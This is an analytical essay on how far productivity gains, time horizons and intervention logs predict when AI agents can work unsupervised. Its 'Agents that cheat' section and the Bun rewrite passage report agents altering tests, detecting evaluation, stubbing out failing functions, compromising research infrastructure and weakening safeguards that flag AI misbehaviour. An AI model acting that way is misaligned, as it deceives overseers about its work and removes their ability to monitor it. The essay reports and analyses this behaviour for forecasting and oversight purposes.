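OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Suppose an agent can complete 60% of routine two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of difficult ones without help, and never improves. If 26% of the tasks it receives in March are routine, it completes 23% overall. If researchers learn what it is good at and make 72% of its October tasks routine, it completes 46%.

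Researchers may instead have trusted better agents with harder work, and there is more evidence for this. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside and outside the company. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one task of more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. OpenAI also found its own researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If tasks also became harder within each time band, agents improved by more than the published rates suggest.

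Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two tasks that each take a person three hours may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. OpenAI could settle the question by giving the October agents a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

### Google's code changes

Google DeepMind published similar information when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

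AI can write most of the code while people remain involved in most changes. If an agent writes 190 lines of a 200-line change and an engineer writes the other ten, which determine who may see a customer's data, AI has written 95% of the code but the change still needed a person. A forecaster who heard only that AI writes most of Google's code could easily think the company is much closer to autonomy than it is.

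The 88% figure counts a one-word correction the same as a day of joint work, so it could stay the same while the human effort per change fell tenfold. The remaining 12% of changes might also be mostly small updates, such as new version numbers for software libraries, in which case they would make up much less than 12% of the work.

### A gap of 33 to 41 times

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Naam (2026) argued that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam compared 80% time horizons from the two companies' data with benchmark-based estimates. Many of these estimates use a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks, to predict its time horizon on METR's tasks.

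| Source of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress | 111 | 114 |
| ECI, for the best model on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, meaning that agents there would be 80% reliable only on tasks that take a person about that long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

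OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. Treating the two time bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing METR's logistic curve through both points gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate of the 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes and had hardly grown. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 131 days METR has measured on its own tasks since 2023. The same data can therefore suggest fast progress or almost none, depending on the success rate chosen. The 50% estimates deserve more trust, because the 80% horizon is far below two hours, and these two bands contain no tasks shorter than two hours.

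The gap also looks smaller at a 50% success rate. METR's tests cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is about seven times OpenAI's internal figure of 2.2 hours.

### How much of the gap the objections explain

In an addendum, Naam addresses the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks were impossible.

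The objection to the ECI is partly right, because nobody measured an agent finishing 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. The estimate comes from extending the relationship between index scores and horizons well past the task lengths METR could test. Using the best available model instead of the models the companies used also raises the gap at OpenAI from 33 to 133. Even for horizons within the tested range, METR (2026) reports an error of about a factor of two in either direction, and a larger one for recent models. If the ECI-based gap of 33 is too high by a factor of two, the true gap is about 16.

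If the best model in September was Anthropic's, the company's lead could explain part of the 133, but not the 33, which compares like with like. Outsiders also can't check how well Anthropic's agents perform on its staff's work. Naam complains that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a November assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research.

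Impossible requests could explain much more of the gap. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but a busy researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that isn't in the code or analyze data that no longer exists. If 15% of requests are like this, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as METR's original one for GPT-5, the 94% horizon is about a fifth to a sixth of the 80% horizon. This alone would reduce the gap from 33 to about 6. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 80% at any task length.

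Neither company's share of impossible requests is known, but 15% isn't far-fetched. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken even in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark. Impossible requests have a much smaller effect at a 50% success rate, where a 15% share would shorten the horizon by only about a third, which is another reason to prefer the 50% comparison.

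The companies and METR also define success and task length differently. METR scores the finished work, whereas OpenAI's figure also requires that nobody intervened. If an agent sensibly asks which of two databases the researcher meant, the answer counts as an intervention, even though a new employee who asked the same question would not have failed.

Task length also depends on who does the task, and the people METR timed were new to each one. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the project, a task estimated at two hours might take one of METR's testers six. Correcting for a threefold difference would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to 11, or from 6 to 2 if 15% of requests are also impossible. In the second case, an error of a factor of two in METR's horizons could explain the remaining gap.

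The objections could therefore explain the whole gap, but only with values that nobody has measured. They are less able to explain the slow growth that Naam points out. A fixed share of impossible requests, or a fixed difference in how people estimate time, would shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. The objections could explain slower growth only if something changed during the year, such as researchers delegating harder tasks.

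A gap of this size is consistent with METR's own findings. It has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. In the same January note, METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Naam's comparison is a good argument against applying a benchmark horizon directly to a company's work, but a much weaker argument that METR measured its own tasks wrongly or that the growth Kinniment and colleagues report on verifiable tasks isn't real.

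An agent may fail because it lacks ability or because the request was unclear. The difference hardly matters to a firm deciding whether to keep a supervisor, because someone still has to notice when a request is unclear.

### Why working code still needs a person

Much of what an employee knows about a task never appears in the request. Suppose the online shop's developer asks an agent to make the search page faster, and the agent stores the results of common searches for a day. The page loads quickly and passes its tests, but the shop changes its prices every hour, so customers now see outdated prices. An experienced colleague would have known about the hourly changes and avoided the mistake without being told. A contractor new to the shop might have made it too, which is why giving an agent more context can help as much as making it more capable.

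Requests can also be vague because the person hasn't yet decided what they want. A researcher who asks for a chart of training errors may realise only after seeing it that the errors should be grouped by data source. The agent did what the researcher asked, but the follow-up request would still appear in the log as an intervention. Better agents may guess such preferences more often, but the researcher can't state them in advance.

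A third reason agents still need a person is that tests don't capture every aspect of quality. In 2025, METR's reviewers found that none of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempts they checked were ready to merge, although some of the code worked. Agents are now far better. *FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison.

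The 2025 and 2026 results come from different tasks and graders, so the difference between them doesn't measure the rate of progress. But a maintainer who received those changes would still have to reject or repair about half of them, and would have to read them all to find out which ones.

Stricter standards also limit how much usable work an agent can gain from a higher test score. If an agent passes the tests on 90% of tasks and maintainers accept half of the passing solutions, it produces usable solutions for 45% of tasks. A perfect test score would raise this only to 50%. Beyond that, the agent has to fix the problems maintainers object to, and a benchmark scored by tests alone would not measure that improvement.

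### Agents that cheat

Automatic tests are the most obvious replacement for a human checker, but they work best at catching honest mistakes. An agent that cheats may alter the test or write code that detects when it is being tested, so the test passes even though the fault remains.

The security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for several models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, based on its own tests across 25 scenarios. The last column applies the rule for when a 10-minute check is worth keeping, counting only cheating as failure.

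| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Loss per uncaught case above which the check is worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1,250 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 244 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 125 minutes |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 20 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 minutes |

Agents may cheat more or less often in ordinary work than in Gray Swan's scenarios, so the loss figures are only illustrative. But Google's two models differ almost eightfold in how often they cheat, so a firm cannot judge an agent by the company that made it. Even a low rate leaves some risk when agents do a lot of work. At 0.8%, there is a 55% chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 independent runs.

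OpenAI has had failures with agents at work that its success rates would not capture. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. That summer, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In an October incident report, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. A company that replaces human reviewers with automatic monitoring therefore also has to stop its agents from changing the monitors.

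## How supervised use can bring autonomy closer

When OpenAI's researchers correct an agent that is helping with their research, they are also helping to build its successor, because that research goes into the next model. This is the best argument against dismissing productivity gains as evidence about autonomy. Even if these gains are a poor measure of what an AI can do alone, supervised use may bring unsupervised operation sooner.

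The argument mixes two claims. The first is that productivity gains are a sign of coming autonomy, because people get faster as the AI gets closer to doing their job alone. The second is that these gains help cause autonomy, because people who use AI supply data, money and research that developers need to make it autonomous. Either claim can be true without the other. If AI doubles the speed of AI research, the resulting models might soon do an accountant's job, even if accountants had gained almost nothing from earlier models. Accountants might also become twice as fast without bringing the automation of their work any closer.

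### Corrections and revenue

When the online shop's developer asks for the missing security notice, the session records the original request, the flawed draft and the correction. If the company that makes the agent is allowed to train on the session, it gets an example of a mistake that kept the agent from working alone.

Examples of real failures are hard to collect without supervised use. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss the idea that driving systems and travel-booking agents need to encounter real failures to learn from them. That takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. Supervision makes them more willing, since a developer who reviews every change can benefit from an agent that is wrong 30% of the time. Tesla's customers have similarly supplied billions of miles of driving while supervising the car.

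Usage can quickly feed back into a product. In 2025, Cursor, whose code editor most developers used in METR's first trial, retrained its code-completion model on whether users accepted or rejected suggestions. The service handled over 400 million requests a day. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. But users can accept incorrect suggestions, and part of the gain came from withholding weak ones, which does little to help a model finish a task alone.

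An AI provider can learn about failures too rare for any one customer to notice. At a 99.9% success rate, a firm that delegates ten tasks a day has about one failure every 100 days, while a provider that handles a million tasks a day has 1,000 failures daily. If users catch 80% of them, the provider gets 800 corrections a day. The other 200 failures look like successes, and they probably include many of the errors that matter most for autonomy, because people miss them. Privacy also limits what providers can learn. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic excluded business customers' data from training by default.

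Revenue from supervised use helps bring autonomy closer even when a provider can't train on the work, because it buys computing power for the next models. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

Revenue also affects which abilities developers work on. In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy said coding had progressed dramatically because computers can check code automatically and because businesses pay so much for AI coding that AI companies assign more people to improving it. Customers who intend to keep checking the AI's work will pay little for the last nines of reliability, which save them hardly any time. A provider has a stronger financial reason to pursue those nines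 if it expects customers to stop checking once it achieves them.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

Supervised use can bring autonomy closer most directly in AI research, because the people it speeds up are the ones making the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI but has not yet built a system that can design its successor alone.

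METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of how much this delegation speeds up progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

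The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The table shows how much this changes the forecast for an ability that was expected to take another four years at the old rate.

| Estimate | Rate compared with before | Time for four years of earlier progress |
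|---|---|---|
| Low end of METR's plausible range | 1.3 | 3.1 years |
| Benchmark estimate including all developers' models | 1.4 | 2.9 years |
| Benchmark estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 | 2.1 years |
| High end of METR's plausible range | 3 | 1.3 years |

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

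Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

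Anthropic also had a reason to want to look fast. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment for the assessment. Its estimate surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

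### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra infers that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth and computing power still grows at the same rate, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives labour and experiments equal weight, so that

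speed-up of algorithmic progress = √(speed-up of researchers' labour)

Tripling algorithmic progress would therefore require speeding up labour ninefold. Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

The implied labour speed-up depends heavily on the inputs. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration and algorithms previously supplied half the growth, the 1.9-fold estimate implies a labour speed-up of about 6-fold, while the 1.4-fold estimate implies only about 2.7-fold, before any adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find. The staff's twelvefold estimate only weakly supports the higher figure, because developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

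Even the high estimate would not mean that AI can do research alone. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Anthropic's researchers may therefore have been several times faster while still being needed for the most important work.

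Productivity gains in AI research probably bring autonomy closer, though by an uncertain amount. The evidence comes from one company, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. Anthropic's index also covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether models are improving as quickly at the judgement that agents still lack.

### Programmers' tools became agents

Software is the best case for treating productivity gains from AI assistance as a sign of approaching autonomy. In June 2021, GitHub previewed Copilot, which suggested the next few lines of code. By the end of 2025, agents could carry out whole programming tasks.

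Karpathy's public comments show how abruptly the last stage came. In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that agents someone would employ like an intern were about a decade away. Coding agents had been "net unhelpful" on nanochat, Karpathy's small language-model project, because they kept misunderstanding its unusual code. In February 2026, Karpathy wrote, with some caveats, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

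Karpathy changed his mind less than it seems. His estimate of a decade was for an agent resembling an employee, one that remembers what you say and can use any program on a computer. Willison pointed out at the time that coding agents were already useful by a narrower definition. But Karpathy knew the tools well, and he still found them unhelpful two months before they began to work.

The trials of assisted programming did not predict autonomous agents any better. AI sped up programmers in the 2023 Copilot trial but slowed down experienced developers in early 2025. Anyone extrapolating from those two results would have expected AI to become less useful, but agents began to work less than a year later.

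In March 2026, Karpathy let an agent run experiments on nanochat's training for two days. It tried 700 changes and found 20 that helped (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Together, those 20 made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. The 680 failures hardly mattered because a short training run was enough to identify each one. Karpathy thinks that agents can optimise any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. However, Karpathy had chosen the measure, and writing nanochat's original code was a different kind of task.

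### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that it took 11 days to translate 535,496 lines. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once at the peak, and the AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At 230 working days a year, that is 690 days of work against 11, or more than a sixtyfold speed-up. (Sumner says nobody would have done it by hand, so this is not time saved.)

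The rewrite was still an assisted task. Sumner spent three hours planning it with Claude, tested the method on three of the 1,448 files, and then monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. Early on, the agents disrupted each other's work by running version-control commands in shared folders. Later, when Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced functions containing errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The tests would probably have exposed the empty functions eventually, so the project might have succeeded without this instruction, but more slowly.

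Sumner didn't have to read every line, because other copies of Claude reviewed each change and Bun's existing tests made over a million checks. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults that those checks missed, and the team has since fixed them. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, but some outside evidence suggests that the rewrite works. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in the released version of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

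Few projects suit agents as well as Bun's rewrite in Rust. The old version already did what the new one had to do, so nobody needed to decide what the program was for. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks that repeating the rewrite takes an extremely thorough set of tests, a motivated engineer who knows the code and a large budget. A sixtyfold speed-up in translating existing code therefore gives little idea of how well an agent would design a new product alone.

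### Chess teams outlasted the first engine victories

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov, who described both events in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), attributed the amateurs' win to their skill at directing their engines.

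People could still improve on a chess engine's play at least eight years after Deep Blue beat the best human player. Beating a person who works alone is a lower standard than playing so well that a person's help adds nothing. A forecaster who concluded from Deep Blue's victory that people had nothing left to contribute would have been much too early.

The human contribution to mixed chess teams did fade. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen was asking whether people would soon stop improving on the engines' play. As engines grew stronger, a person who overruled one was increasingly likely to choose a worse move. Too few tournaments allowed mixed teams for the change to be dated precisely. The uplift people got from engines was an early sign that engines would stop needing human help, but that took more than a decade.

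Supervised use contributed much less to the autonomy of chess engines. Developers could test each new version in thousands of games against the old one, with no human player. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without studying any human games, and then beat the leading engine Stockfish 28–0 with 72 draws. Developers depend less on users' corrections when a computer can score the outcome, as it can in chess, than when only people can judge the work. Corrections are also less reliable when the work is of that second kind.

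### Doctors, AI and both together

In 2016, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Many experiments have since compared people, AI and the two together.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. A trial that compared only people with and without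 the AI would have found the 14-point improvement but missed that the AI was more accurate on its own.

In mammography, combining radiologists with AI has done better. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023), Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI read scans from 55,581 women, then compared the cancers that different combinations of these readers would have found.

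| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists. The study began in 2021, so this was roughly on Hinton's schedule. But a radiologist working with the AI found 15 cancers that the AI alone would have missed. Even "AI alone" involved doctors, because radiologists discussed every flagged scan before recalling the patient.

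Sweden's MASAI breast-screening trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women, tested how much AI could reduce radiologists' reading. The AI sorted scans by risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. This cut the number of readings by 44%. In *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which showed that the AI group did no worse. The AI replaced the second reader for most women, but a radiologist still looked at every scan.

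An AI that reads images of the eye became autonomous much earlier. In 2018, US regulators authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist having to read them. In its main trial it detected 87% of cases, short of the 90% that counts as one nine. The disease usually develops slowly and patients who test negative are due another test in a year, so a later test may catch a missed case. Many patients would otherwise have had no eye examination at all. The trial tested the system working alone, so there was no productivity gain from assistance on which to base a prediction.

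Neither the productivity gain from AI assistance nor the AI's skill explains why the eye test became autonomous before mammography. The mammography AI still worked alongside a radiologist even though it matched the performance of two, while the eye test AI worked alone despite missing one case in eight.

### Cheap checks, reversible errors and retries

The cases differ in how cheaply someone can find an error, whether they can undo it and whether the AI can try again.

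| Work | Finding an error | Undoing it | Trying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting Bun | Over a million automatic checks | Restore the old version | As often as the budget allows |
| Training a chess engine | The result of the game | Start a new game | Millions of games |
| Reading mammograms | A missed cancer may take years to appear | The cancer may have spread | At the next screening |
| Driving on a motorway | A crash is obvious, a near miss may not be | Impossible after an injury | Not in that moment |

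An AI can be less reliable and still be worth using unchecked if its errors are easy to reverse. In the 60-minute example, if an uncaught failure loses 1,000 minutes, dropping a 10-minute check is worthwhile only at a success rate above 99%. If the shop can restore the previous version so quickly that a failure loses only 50 minutes, the threshold falls to 80%, so an agent could become worth using unchecked without improving.

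Retries raise the reliability an AI can reach, but only as far as the checker allows. Suppose a program tests every attempt, always accepts correct work and wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect work, and the agent tries until something passes. If attempts are independent, the share of accepted work that is wrong is

(1 − p) × 0.01 / (p + (1 − p) × 0.01)

If an agent retries until a checker accepts its answer, and the checker is 100 times more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, an agent that is right 70% of the time becomes right 99.6% of the time. For an agent that is right only 3% of the time, like the one experimenting on nanochat, 24% of accepted answers are still wrong. More attempts give a weak checker more chances to accept a wrong answer. On software tasks where maintainers reject half the solutions that pass the tests, retrying until the tests pass would not be enough to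 replace the reviewer.

In November 2025, Karpathy wrote that AI learns well when it can start a task afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. These conditions can hold while an AI is learning but not when it is at work. A coding agent can practise on a copy of a shop's database thousands of times, but if it deletes the real one and there is no backup, it can't try again. Practice makes the agent more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the harm a mistake would do.

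Supervised use can also lead to new automated checks. After finding that the agent left out the security notice, the shop's developer can write a test that fails whenever an address changes without a message to the old one. The test catches that mistake in every later version, whichever agent writes the code, so nobody has to look for it again. Sumner did something similar by changing the reviewing agents' instructions rather than fixing the code by hand. A team that turns each correction into a test gradually needs its reviewer less for recurring mistakes, though it still needs one for new mistakes.

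## How much weight a forecaster should give each signal

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how soon the online shop's agent could work unsupervised, and has encouraging results from a staff survey, a trial of assisted work, a benchmark and a log of interventions. The more likely a result would be even if autonomy were still far off, the less it should change the forecast.

### Likelihood ratios

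The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is the probability of seeing it if autonomy is near, divided by the probability of seeing it if autonomy is far. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast where it was, and a ratio below 1 makes autonomy look further off.

In a hypothetical example, the shop installs a new version of its agent that gets either 99.9% of routine changes right ("near") or 95% ("far"). Before seeing any evidence, the forecaster puts the odds of "near" at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

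A trial using the 60-minute task then shows a 3.8-fold speed-up, with a standard error of 0.6. The true speed-up would be 4.0 if autonomy is near and 3.3 if it is far, so a result of 3.8 is only about 1.3 times as likely if autonomy is near as if it is far. The odds that autonomy is near rise to 1.3 to 3, a probability of 30%.

The next signal is a fall in interventions in the shop's log. Developers, who read every change, corrected the old version on one task in five but have not needed to correct the new one in 25 tasks. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time has a 97.5% chance of completing 25 tasks without a correction, and one that is right 95% of the time has a 28% chance. The result is 3.5 times as likely with the more reliable agent, so the odds rise to 4.55 to 3, a probability of 60%.

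A larger trial would make the uplift result more informative. With 16 times as many tasks, the standard error would fall to 0.15, and the same 3.8-fold speed-up would have a ratio of about 60. But the forecaster would also need to know the checking time precisely. If checks took 11 minutes instead of 10, even the better agent would give only a 3.7-fold speed-up.

### Signals with a common cause

Multiplying 1.3 by 3.5 assumes that the trial and the log are independent once we know how good the agent is. They aren't independent if the trial timed the same 25 tasks. An agent that made no mistakes on those tasks would speed them up fourfold no matter how often it failed on others, so the trial would add nothing to the log. The forecaster should then use only the 3.5, which gives 54% instead of 60%.

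A shared bias does more damage, because collecting more of the same evidence doesn't remove it. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that developers have begun giving the agent only easy tasks, which either version would get right 99.9% of the time. Allowing for that chance, the worse version would have a 51% chance of 25 clean tasks, and the ratio would fall from 3.5 to 1.9. For 100 clean tasks, the ratio would be just under 3 instead of about 150, and no number of clean tasks could raise it above 3. To learn more, the forecaster would have to find out whether the tasks had changed, for example by giving the agent a random sample of the old ones.

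In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast the automation of coding from three trends: coding uplift, AI company revenue and time horizons (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. But better models raise all three measures. The methods also share a forecast of computing power and algorithms, and the same people chose the parameters for each. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views. Agreement between the three methods is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated forecasts.

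### Ranking the signals

For a firm asking whether an agent could soon do an ordinary office task unsupervised, a reasonable order from weakest to strongest is:

| Signal | Why it might appear while autonomy is still far off |
|---|---|
| Self-reported speed | People misjudge how much faster they are |
| Measured uplift | People are repairing the failures |
| 50% and 80% time horizons | The firm's tasks are less tidy than the test's, and rare failures don't show |
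| Fewer interventions in real work | People delegate easier tasks or stop reading the output |
| Unsupervised operation at the operator's own risk | The operator has picked an easy part of the job |

Self-reports can be wrong by a large factor. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work, with the figure reaching twelvefold in October 2026. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI's median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep AI models, which by the same calculation implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, less than the 1.7 that simple proportionality gives. Tadepalli also suspects that asking for a multiple inflates the answers,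 since someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say 1,100% more productive.

Changes in self-reports may be more reliable than their level. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's surveys put coding uplift at 1.25 with one model and at 4 with another about seven months later. The group tracks uplift minus 1, which rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But a steady bias doesn't cancel out of this calculation. If staff always overstated their speed by 20%, true uplift rose from 1.04 to 3.3, and the doubling time was 1.2 months. The two survey figures were also calculated differently, the earlier as a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later as a geometric mean. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months instead, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

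A controlled trial removes the misjudgement, but the speed-up it measures levels off even as the AI's failures keep falling. Very large speed-ups are more informative. If people must spend 10% of a job's original hours on checking, the speed-up across the whole job cannot exceed 10-fold. A measured 20-fold speed-up would therefore show that they had given up much of the checking, but not that it was safe to do so.

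Time horizons rank higher because nobody repairs the agent's work during the test. The 50% horizon is better for tracking the pace of progress because it depends less on the fitted curve. The 80% horizon is closer to the reliability a firm needs. The two can give very different impressions of the same agent. Cotra notes that METR's set had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably.

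The choice of tasks matters even more. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that agents' 50% horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks when the work is easy to check and needs few new ideas. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, Greenblatt thinks it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. By these estimates, the same agent's horizon could differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between two kinds of software work. Naam's comparison of benchmark and internal horizons suggests that the gap between benchmarks and real work may be even larger.

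An intervention log deserves more weight than a benchmark because it covers the requests people actually make. Its main weakness is that interventions also fall when reviewers stop reading the work. A firm can test for this by having someone carefully examine a random sample of the uncorrected work.

A forecaster should give the most weight to a firm that still uses an agent's work without reviewing it after a year of covering the cost of its mistakes. Such a firm sees failures that outsiders don't and has a reason to stop if they become too expensive. The signal is much weaker if customers bear the losses, or if investors will fund them for the sake of growth. Tesla's decision to remove its safety monitors, for example, reflected how much risk the company would accept as well as how safely its cars drove. This evidence also arrives late, so a forecaster who waits for it gets little warning.

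### When the order changes

If an uncaught failure would be very damaging, the question may be whether the agent is right 99.99% of the time or only 99.9%. The speed-up is 4.0 in both cases. A run of 100 clean tasks favors a 99.9% agent over a 95% one by a likelihood ratio of 150, but favors a 99.99% agent over a 99.9% one by only 1.1. Raising that second ratio to 15 takes 3,000 clean tasks. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks is therefore almost useless for this question, and the forecaster needs a large volume of real work and evidence about how the operator limits the damage from a failure.

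If failures do so little harm that an 80% success rate is acceptable, an 80% horizon measured on similar tasks is almost enough by itself to predict whether AI can do the work autonomously. A forecaster might then give it more weight than months of intervention logs from a different kind of work.

The 50% horizon is more useful when automatic checks are easy to run, because an agent can retry until its work passes. Greenblatt also points out that an agent can write tests and use them to keep improving its work, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. Where checking takes a lot of work, intervention logs also become less reliable, because errors that nobody has time to find look like successes.

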